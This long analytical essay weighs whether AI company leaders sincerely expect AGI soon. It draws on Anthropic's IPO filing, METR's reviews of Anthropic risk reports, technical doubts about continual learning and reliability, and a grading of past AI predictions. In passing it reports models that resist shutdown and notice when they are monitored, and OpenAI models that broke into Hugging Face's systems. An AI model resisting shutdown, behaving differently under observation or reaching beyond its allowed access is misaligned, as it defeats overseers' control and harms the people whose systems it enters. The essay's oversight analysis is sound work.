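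In early November Anthropic went further and stated in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Ajeya Cotra reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, but was writing in a personal capacity. To meet the threshold, AI capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI's own contribution must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to, say, a larger supply of chips.

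Anthropic also warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), from Axios, counts the warnings among the most extreme in the history of such filings. A month before the public filing, The Straits Times ran *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), with an AI-generated summary that listed models that resist shutdown and models that notice when people are monitoring them.

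Mowshowitz thinks the same document plays down the danger "quite a lot". Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly, he says, and only in the passive voice, which avoids naming who would be responsible. It treats most problems of alignment (getting AI to do what its makers intend) as routine engineering. He thinks the company wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

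These readings are more compatible than they seem. Anthropic devotes 90 pages of the filing to risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), but Nolan's headline also lists the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation among the risks. A few lines on extinction are extraordinary compared with another company's prospectus, but mild compared with what Hubinger says in public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* similarly argues that Anthropic is right to issue its other warnings but has understated the risks.

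Critics have a good reply to the risk factors. Lawyers put them in so that shareholders who lose money can't complain that nobody warned them, and a company gets sued for leaving a risk out far more often than for putting one in. Mentioning extinction costs Anthropic almost nothing. (Nor is it easy to picture the lawsuit.)

The statements about self-improvement are harder to dismiss, because they describe what the company is doing and how fast. Anthropic's directors also put their names to them in a prospectus, where a misleading claim could expose them to the most liability. That weighs against the objection a critic can raise, that a prospectus exists to sell shares and no story would sell them better than a machine that improves itself. The wording does leave room for retreat, since a claim that something "may imminently" happen can be true even if it never does.

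If Mowshowitz is right, the prospectus also weakens the version of the promotion theory that says AI companies use fear to attract interest. Investors seemed the most likely audience for that tactic, yet when Anthropic wrote to them at length, it put self-improvement at the centre of its plan and discussed extinction only briefly.

### How sixteen employees became a safety finding

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it assesses how dangerous its own models are. METR has reviewed several of them with access to non-public material. These reviews are about the best source there is on whether a company says the same things in private as it does in public.

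In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had already become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of sixteen employees. On the key question, Anthropic reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

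METR criticized this survey in May in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Even so, five of the sixteen employees initially chose a different answer. Anthropic then messaged only those five to clarify what they meant. Four changed to the lowest answer. The fifth never directly answered, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

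The questionnaire's wording also encouraged low answers. Its introduction said that Anthropic would use it to rule the higher danger level out or in, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR had no reason to think that anyone at Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

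METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested this, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. But METR thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to show that the risk was very low.

When Anthropic surveyed some of its staff, nearly a third first gave answers implying that the model might soon replace a junior colleague. Anthropic went back and asked them whether they were sure. A company determined to exaggerate its AI would have publicized the first answers.

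### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August 2026 has a section on its updated threshold for automated AI research, and it covers Model 2, an unreleased system. Model 2 is more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company said it was seeing signs of acceleration in automated research and raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

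In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the differences. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

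METR then calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. This was not METR's estimate of the overall speed-up. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

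| Statement | Who could read it | The pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August report, public version | Everyone | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's August report, private version | Anthropic and METR | Just below 2; "plausible" that it is above 2 |
| METR's calculation from one private indicator | Everyone, from November | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's S-1, early November | Investors and everyone else | "May imminently meet" the threshold of 2 |
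| METR's review, 5 November | Everyone | "Plausible" that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July |

Anthropic's public statement suggested a slower pace of AI than its private estimate did, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if it were inflating the pace for publicity. The gap is small, and the public sentence was literally consistent with the company's best guess. But a reader told "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily imagine 1.4, and wouldn't guess that the company's estimate was close to 2 or that it thought the true figure might already be higher than 2. Anthropic's doubt doesn't widen the gap, though, since it thought the true figure was more likely to be below its estimate than above it.

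Outsiders who suspected the companies of exaggerating also made forecasts that were too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In late September, Anthropic had publicly estimated at least 1.5. METR's measurement, published alongside its review, was about 2, with wide uncertainty. Mowshowitz writes that people inside the companies had been "shouting from the rooftops" that things were moving fast, and he wonders why anyone was surprised.

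One reply from critics, which has some force, is that Anthropic had a motive to understate this number. A higher one could have meant admitting that its models had crossed one of its own warning thresholds. In February the company had also accepted an obligation to publish more comprehensive risk reports if it became less sure that its models fell short. A company that shades every statement in its own favour would therefore say "not yet" in a risk report and "imminently" in a prospectus. On this view, the August report shows only that Anthropic's interests now favoured a low number.

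However, Anthropic told its safety evaluator, METR, much the same thing in confidence as it told investors, which would be strange if the claim were hype. A publicity motive could explain the public wording, but not why the private estimate was close to 2, unless Anthropic was also fooling METR or itself.

The other reply is about secrecy. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but Jessica Taylor was already complaining about secret evidence in 2019. Now, though, an outside group has seen the evidence. METR told readers where the redactions mattered and, according to Brinsa, conceded that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would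 be ideal".

METR's independence isn't perfect either. Anthropic could have vetoed the May review and an October one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers a different part of the August report. Anthropic vetoed neither and redacted nothing. METR criticised the company's reasoning in May and its wording in November, so it is hard to see METR as a mouthpiece for Anthropic.

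### Staff expectations and public expectations

In October 2026 Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap*, which compares August surveys of its own staff and of US adults. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

If AGI is a story that the company tells outsiders, then the staff have fallen for it too. That is useful to know, but the 91% needs some care:

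- It covers only those who responded. Suppose that 60% of staff did, and that the rest would have split evenly (both figures are invented). The share for the whole company would then be 0.6 × 91 + 0.4 × 50, or about 75%.
- The employer was asking, and many of the staff owned shares that the company was about to offer to the public. METR's findings about the February questionnaire are a reminder that Anthropic's staff surveys can lean, although that one leaned towards modest answers.
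- A Nobel-level discovery isn't AGI. An AI could find a new class of antibiotics and still be hopeless at most jobs.
- The staff are not the executives. A sincere workforce is compatible with a cynical chief executive, though he would have to be a good actor.

Staff and the public agree about AI's present abilities, which suggests that they differ mainly about how fast it will improve. Staff may know better, because they see unreleased models and the trend those models are on. Or they may have taken the job because they already tended to expect trends to continue. The survey can't separate these explanations, and both are probably true.

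Informal polls on the company's internal Slack also give a more private sign of what staff believe. According to Brinsa, staff voting with emoji said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence about productivity. It's better evidence of sincerity, because the polls were for colleagues, not potential investors.

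### What is left of the promotion charge

The claim that executives are lying about how fast AI is moving now looks very weak for Anthropic. Amodei expressed the underlying fear in 2013, before he had anything to gain, and his company has stayed consistent with it in a confidential report and in a prospectus that buyers can sue over. There is much less evidence that OpenAI and Nvidia are sincere, though Altman's 2015 post is some. Alexander's defence of the industry relies heavily on the evidence about Amodei, so it shouldn't be extended to Brockman or Jensen Huang.

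The case for sincerity doesn't answer the complaint about loose talk of AGI. Anthropic's threshold is a defined number, so METR could check it and argue about whether the answer was 1.97 or 2, but nobody can check "Welcome to the AGI era" that way. Sincerity also doesn't answer the charge of regulatory capture, because a person who honestly fears AI can still propose rules that happen to suit his own company.

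There is a stronger case that companies choose their emphasis to suit the audience. Anthropic appears to have played down the danger when addressing investors, and the speed of its research in its risk report. No one has shown that either was a lie. A planner who reads only one kind of document will get a slanted picture, and the slant won't always be towards hype.

The case for self-selection is stronger too, and self-selection limits how far a company head's sincerity should move a planner's estimate. The planner who moved only from 40% to 41% when a company head called AGI near thought he would say so with 95% probability if AGI was coming by 2030 and 90% if it wasn't. If she now decides that he is sincere and well informed, she might cut the 90% to 70%, since he would sometimes notice that AGI was far off and say so. Her estimate then becomes (0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.70),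 or about 48%. She can't go much below 70%, because a man who has expected superintelligence since 2013 will probably still expect it soon in many of the cases where it is late.

She could learn more from the companies' internal forecasts. Anthropic gave METR its predictions of how a future model would score. Once a model exists, comparing its scores with such predictions shows whether the company privately expected progress to be faster or slower than it was. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should see the unredacted evidence and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena it.

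## The case that AGI or its effects are further off, whatever the motives

Company leaders can sincerely believe their AGI forecasts and still get the date wrong. Some critics think present AI lacks abilities that more computing power won't supply. Others think AI may well improve as fast as the companies say, but hospitals, courts and firms will need decades to make full use of it.

### Abilities that present models may lack

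The computer scientist Cal Newport writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI and that we are "many, many key technical innovations" away from it, if it is possible at all. Other technical doubters are more specific about what is missing.

One possible obstacle to AGI is the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. A language model stops learning when its training ends. It can keep notes and reread them, but after six months in an office it would have improved only as much as its notes allowed, while a human recruit would also have improved in ways nobody wrote down. In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, called this "a huge bottleneck" and argued that AGI was not around the corner.

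The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks AI lacks more than memory. People who work on a hard problem gradually find better ways to picture it, which is why sleeping on it can help. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that today's AI can't do this. He added that research on continual learning mostly tries to stop models from forgetting old skills. He called these ideas hypotheses.

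Another complaint is that models generalise badly: they cope poorly with tasks unlike those in their training. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on Patel's podcast in November 2025 that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". Patel found indirect support for this in the fact that AI companies were paying other firms to build environments where models practise using a web browser or Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that this makes little sense if an AI that learns like a person is close, since such an AI could learn these tools on the job. But a company might also buy the environments because they improve the product it sells this year.

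Reliability is a separate problem from ability. Suppose an agent handles 70% of a firm's invoices correctly. If it always succeeds with the same 70%, the firm can assign it those and have a clerk handle the rest. If it fails at random, the clerk has to check every invoice. Narayanan found that none of the agent benchmarks his team looked at distinguished between these cases. When the team measured reliability directly in models released over about two years, it had risen by only five or ten percentage points, while accuracy had risen sharply.

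The most direct evidence on judgment comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the research questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing time for experiments. The findings weren't online yet, so the agents couldn't look them up. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. On a scale of 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1.

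The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They fixed crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. They failed at deciding what was worth doing:

- One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
- Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, on the strength of small and weak experiments.
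- When AI reviewers told them that the research design was poor, they added caveats and carried on.
- Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways, so the problem wasn't limited to one company's model, though both companies have since released stronger models. An older result also points to longer timelines. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas, but the advantage disappeared once experts carried the ideas out.

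### What 475 researchers thought in early 2025

Many AI researchers shared the technical doubt before the advances of 2026. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked how likely it was that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI. Of 475 researchers, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely" in the survey, which the society published in March 2025, according to Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. (Daniel Kokotajlo has since moved the forecast in that headline much earlier.)

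The survey question didn't mention a date, so the 76% result doesn't show that most of these experts think AGI is far off. A researcher who thought AGI needed one more good idea, and expected somebody to have it by 2028, would also have answered "unlikely". It's also unclear what counted as a current approach, because OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, only six months before the survey came out. Some of the respondents would probably answer differently now.

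### What the results of 2026 changed

Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In autumn 2026 an AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge then proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

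Two years earlier, Patel had asked Dario Amodei why models that had read nearly everything never connected ideas from different fields to discover something. They now do this routinely in mathematics, which weakens Narayanan's claim in July that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" in which a scientist links two unrelated problems. He allowed for a few exceptions in narrow domains, but by November the exceptions included hundreds of important results.

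The doubters' better answer relies on the difference between verifiable and open-ended tasks. A task is verifiable if a computer can quickly check the result, for example by running a proof checker or a program's tests. A model can practise such a task millions of times and learn from what worked. Nobody can score a business strategy or a choice of research question that way. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on the two kinds of task. If they are right, we should expect AI systems to produce exceptional mathematics while they are still unable to do open-ended work such as running a school.

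The philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence, even within mathematics, that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel, who quotes him, replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. Patel seems right to me on the limited point that whatever ability AI lacks has held it back much less than most people expected.

The results don't resolve the complaint about continual learning. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. The results don't resolve the complaint about reliability either, because a proof checker discards failed attempts. A model that fails nine times out of ten can still prove a theorem, but a hospital using it would have to deal with the failures.

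Narayanan divides a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it (testing, maintenance and answering for the result). He thinks writing code was only about a third of the work. If AI makes that third ten times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole job takes 2/3 + 1/30, or 70%, of the time it used to. Even instant code would make the engineer only 1.5 times as fast. This fits his report that companies still need their engineers, and release software moderately faster, when AI writes nearly all the code.

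AI research may already have passed that ceiling. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that METR credited AI with 80% of the rough doubling in Anthropic's pace. That implies AI alone sped up the work by a factor of about 1.8, though the estimate is very uncertain. If it is right, either coding is a bigger share of AI research than of ordinary software work, or AI already helps with more than coding.

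### Why institutions could set the pace

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the argument for slow diffusion in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change a great deal. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, divides the process into four stages:

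1. *Invention.* Researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model.
2. *Innovation.* Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. *Early adoption.* Individuals try the products, for instance by making simple apps.
4. *Adaptation.* Organisations, professions and laws change to suit the technology.

Faster laboratory progress shortens the first stage and perhaps the second, but the later stages depend on how quickly people retrain, reorganise and agree on new rules. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor, for example, gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

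Medicine shows how much a slow stage can matter. If finding a drug takes four years and testing it on patients takes ten, an AI that finds the drug in an afternoon cuts the total from fourteen years to ten. A drug found in 2028 would then reach pharmacies in 2038. A more capable AI couldn't shorten this much further unless somebody changed how the trials work.

Kapoor and colleagues don't regard the ten years as fixed. They ask, for example, whether regulators could accept more testing by computer simulation. They think many AI company heads ignore such bottlenecks, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who assume that superintelligence would overcome them. Defenders of existing professions, they say, recognize the bottlenecks but often want to keep them. Kapoor and colleagues take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously, and expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly.

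Narayanan's best example is translation. He says AI was almost as good as human translators nearly a decade ago, yet the number of working translators has stayed roughly stable. That is decent evidence that AI's ability alone doesn't remove jobs. It's weaker evidence about AGI, because a translator whose job changes can move to tasks that AI does badly, and AGI would by definition leave few of those.

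All of this is compatible with AGI arriving soon. Narayanan agrees that AGI has arrived in one sense, since existing models could transform the economy once people remove the obstacles to using them. He expects that to take a couple of decades. A company that announces AGI in 2027 could therefore be right about the technology even if most people's working lives still look fairly familiar in 2030.

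### Research that stays inside the company

People who expect AGI soon reply that AI companies can automate their own research without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt AI, because they are the first users of the models they build. At Anthropic, adoption took months rather than decades. Patel cites the company's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier.

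Patel used to be one of the best-known sceptics about continual learning, and he now expects superintelligence by 2030. He still thinks the missing abilities matter, but he thinks automated researchers will supply them. He argues that AI research has many measures of success that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. AI should therefore become good at AI research the way it became good at mathematics. The methods it finds should also work widely, as the transformer did. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it now underlies most language models. Patel imagines a single year bringing as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

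Cindy Wu, one of his critics, objects that somebody first has to define the measure. She says most of the work of making AGI is turning a vague goal into a number that an AI can't cheat on. Patel answers partly with a study he funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training (the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text) than better model designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and generate more, which needed no expertise outside machine learning. The study shows that a lot of progress came from work AI might soon do, but leaves open whether the same work will produce a system that learns a new job.

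Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of leading companies' progress depends on open-ended research and how much on steadily improving a known score. The dispute depends largely on the answer, because if progress comes mostly from improving a known score, an agent with poor judgment could still speed it up enormously.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts half of Patel's argument. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to be superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years. He says this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature". An AI can also try a million proofs overnight, but it can't practise running a real hospital that way, and a simulated hospital contains only the problems its designers thought of. Paul Christiano, who recently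 joined OpenAI's board, disagrees. He argues in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave humans with very little chance of competing with it.

Ege Erdil and Kokotajlo put numbers on this disagreement in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They differ mainly over a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving AI with a fixed supply of chips until years of progress happen in months. Erdil puts the chance of this at 10–20% over the next three years, and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He works at Google DeepMind, so not everyone inside the AI companies shares their leaders' dates. But 10–20% is a high chance for an event this large, and Erdil agrees that the world needs a plan for it.

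Slow diffusion also offers little protection from an AI that can do harm without being adopted. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July did so without any customer having to buy them first. In a September note, Narayanan conceded that fully automated self-improvement is where human control over AI could break down, and wrote that it may be a better target for regulation than superintelligence.

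### Observations that would favour each side

In the same note, Narayanan predicted that AI could take over 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs without any sudden jump, because people would still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. So anyone with access to an AI company's operations could test his view there years before it could be tested on the whole economy.

| What to watch | Would favour AGI soon | Would favour later AGI or slower effects |
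|---|---|---|
| Newer agents given the questions of unpublished papers | The original authors start accepting the agents' papers | Agents still show poor judgment while their proofs keep improving |
| AI's share of the research at a leading company | Progress speeds up sharply as the share nears 100% | Progress speeds up only modestly |
| Learning on the job | A model masters an unfamiliar job through months of doing it | Companies still have to train models skill by skill |
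| Reliability | Failures become rare and predictable | Accuracy rises but failures stay random |
| Medicine and other regulated work | Institutions cut years from their procedures | Better models arrive and the procedures take as long as before |

The last row tests only how fast the effects arrive. Long drug trials in 2030 would be no evidence against AGI.

Kokotajlo's forecast will be tested first, since he thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. If the year ends without it, he should lower his odds of a very fast takeoff, while Erdil would have little to revise. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online shop Steam, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. If models beat games they had never seen, that would badly weaken the complaint that they generalise poorly, even if AGI were still years away.

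## How earlier dated predictions about AI turned out

Some of the dates that company leaders and other prominent people predicted for AI have already passed. Critics repeatedly cite four of these predictions.

| Who and when | Prediction | Due | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI will read scans better than radiologists | 2021 | AI helped with some scans; radiologists were still in demand |
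| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI will be smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | No such AI existed |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents "may" join the workforce and change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Agents had begun to change programming, but little other work |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | June to September 2025 | AI wrote roughly half of the code at Anthropic |

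None of the four came true on time in its plain sense, but they missed in different ways.

### Amodei on computer code

According to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that "in three to six months" programming would reach a point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He said that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it.

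Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. The most charitable reading is that he meant Anthropic's, and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research tested that reading about seven months later in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It estimated that AI was writing around 50% of the lines that engineers merged into the company's shared code, though a few teams had reached 90%. With throwaway scripts included, the company-wide share was probably nearer 90% than 50%. Amodei had just told an interviewer that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said when pressed that this held on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research objected more to these statements than to the missed prediction.

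The share kept rising. In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson put it at 70–90% across the company, according to Fortune (2026). By May, fourteen months after the prediction, Claude was writing more than 80% of merged lines of code, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. That count is probably a little low, because the remaining lines include files that no human wrote either. The company's leaders say 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code.

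At Anthropic, Amodei's prediction came true late, or has very nearly come true. The stricter count was still just short of 90% at fourteen months, so the prediction took at least three times as long as the middle of his range, 4.5 months, and more than twice as long as his outer limit of six months.

For programmers in general it hasn't come true. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) covers more than 15,000 professional developers, who reported between May and July that agents wrote about 47% of their code on average. But this average counts every developer equally, and people who rely on agents presumably produce more code. JetBrains sorts developers into three groups:

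- 31% rely heavily on agents, which write 84% of their code.
- 47% mix agents with their own work, and agents write 40% of it.
- 23% still write mostly by hand, and agents write 10%.

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024. If the heavy users similarly produce eight times as much code as anyone else, agents' share of all code would be (31 × 8 × 0.84 + 47 × 0.40 + 23 × 0.10) / (31 × 8 + 47 + 23), or 72%. That is much closer to Amodei's figure, but still below it more than half a year after the latest date he gave.

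*Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that nobody has measured the share of code written by AI across the whole industry, which leaves room for more favorable judgments of Amodei's prediction. The technology blogger John Gruber had put the prediction in his calendar, expecting to laugh at it a year later. Instead, he wrote in *Claim Chowder* (Daring Fireball, 2026) that 90% might well be right for new lines of code.

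### Altman on agents at work

Altman wrote in *Reflections* in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year. He expected them to "materially change the output of companies". Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, treats this as a failed prediction. He recalls that OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, soon promised a ChatGPT that would fill out paperwork and book hotel rooms. Agents did little of that kind of work in 2025.

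In programming, Altman was closer to right. Code merged per engineer at Anthropic was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. But Anthropic sells these agents, so it isn't a typical company. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), even OpenAI's staff kept using ChatGPT as their default AI tool for months after the company released Codex, its coding agent. Altman's prediction came true on time, came true in 2026, or has not yet come true, depending on how many companies and kinds of work have to change.

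He also wrote "may", which committed him to very little, so the miss is no great embarrassment.

### Musk's moving date

In an April 2024 interview, Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). Elsewhere in the interview he said "probably next year, within two years", according to BusinessLIVE (2024), which extended the deadline to April 2026.

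At Davos in January 2026, Musk said that AI might surpass any human by the end of that year and would do so no later than 2027, NDTV reported. In August he wrote that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, remarks in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk had just quietly pushed back the date. Marcus says he offered Musk a million-dollar bet on each prediction and got no reply. In September Musk said that AI would surpass people in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest, according to Jin (2026) in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*.

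In the 29 months between April 2024 and September 2026, Musk moved his main predicted date back by 24 months, about 83% of the time that had passed. The date was therefore only about five months closer at the end of that period than at the start. The comparison is rough because he worded the claim differently each time.

In November, Musk apparently announced that superintelligence "has arrived". The quotation comes from a news item that srmanuel (2026) reposted on a forum, in *Welcome to the Singularity*, so it may be inaccurate. AI can now prove theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, so it can fairly be called "smarter than any one human" in mathematics. But that isn't true in every field, since Dwarkesh Patel still can't get a model to do his video editor's job. Musk's prediction has therefore missed its date and, on the ordinary reading, still hasn't come true.

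### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016, Hinton told an audience that people should stop training radiologists, because "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". He added that it might take ten years. He was working part-time at Google at the time but didn't run an AI company.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Hinton's prediction about radiologists as missed and reports that their number in the US grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. But a headcount tests his advice to stop training radiologists, not his forecast that AI would read scans better than they do. AI could do that and still leave radiologists plenty of work, since they also examine patients, perform procedures and advise other doctors. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis,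 and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

His advice was bad in any case. US radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, so a country that had followed his advice in 2016 would have been short of new specialists from about 2021, when it still needed them.

### What one hit in five is worth

The AI Forecast Ledger is a website that grades prominent AI predictions. For each one, it records the claim and its deadline, sets a rule for what counts as success, and links to dated evidence. Two AI models then check the verdict. One of them is Grok, made by Musk's company, which is a potential conflict of interest because Musk is among the people being graded. On 4 September 2026, the site listed eleven predictions, of which five were settled. The four in the table above had missed. The fifth correctly predicted that an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International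 Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students.

Five cases are too few to show how often AI predictions come true. One of the five did, a rate of 20%, but the usual 95% range for the underlying rate runs from under 1% to about 72%. The five are also not a random sample, because the site's stated aim is to log the "loudest" predictions, and loud predictions tend to be bold.

The ledger also provides little evidence about company heads in particular. Hinton wasn't one, and neither is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made the prediction that came true. The other three predictions, from Amodei, Altman and Musk, were all wrong. Even if company heads were right half the time, three predictions would all be wrong one time in eight.

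A different selection of predictions would have given company heads a better score. Altman wrote in June 2025 that 2026 would likely bring systems that can figure out new insights, and that year's mathematical proofs show he was right. Amodei said in August 2023 that within two or three years a model might seem, over an hour's conversation, like a generally well-educated person. Many people who used the models of summer 2026 would probably agree that he was right. With these two added, company heads have two hits in five, though this sample is also hand-picked.

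A tally of hits and misses also ignores how confident each forecaster was. The only hit, Yudkowsky's, came from a disagreement with Paul Christiano about the chance of Olympiad gold by 2025. Yudkowsky put it at no less than 16% and Christiano at no more than 8%, so even Yudkowsky allowed that it might well not happen.

A fairer method compares the probabilities that two people gave to what happened. Someone who gave it twice the probability that a rival did gains one "bit" on the rival. Yudkowsky gained log₂(16/8), or one bit. Redwood Research scored Amodei's code prediction in the same way, reading "three to six months" as about a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves 35% for what happened. A sceptic who had given failure a 75% chance would have gained log₂(75/35), or 1.1 bits. Amodei's miss and Yudkowsky's hit are therefore about equally strong evidence, and neither should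 change anyone's opinion of a forecaster very much.

A worse problem with hit rates is that they don't show when predictions were too late. A prediction that something will happen by a certain date can fail only by being too early, so if AI arrives sooner than anyone expected, every such prediction counts as a hit. The same problem affects the much longer record in the State of AI Report's *Predictions*, an annual review led by the AI investor Nathan Benaich. His team graded 69 forecasts for the year ahead and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48% hit rate is not directly comparable with the ledger's 20%, because the team graded its own forecasts and chose events that seemed reasonably likely within a year.

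### Forecasts that were too late

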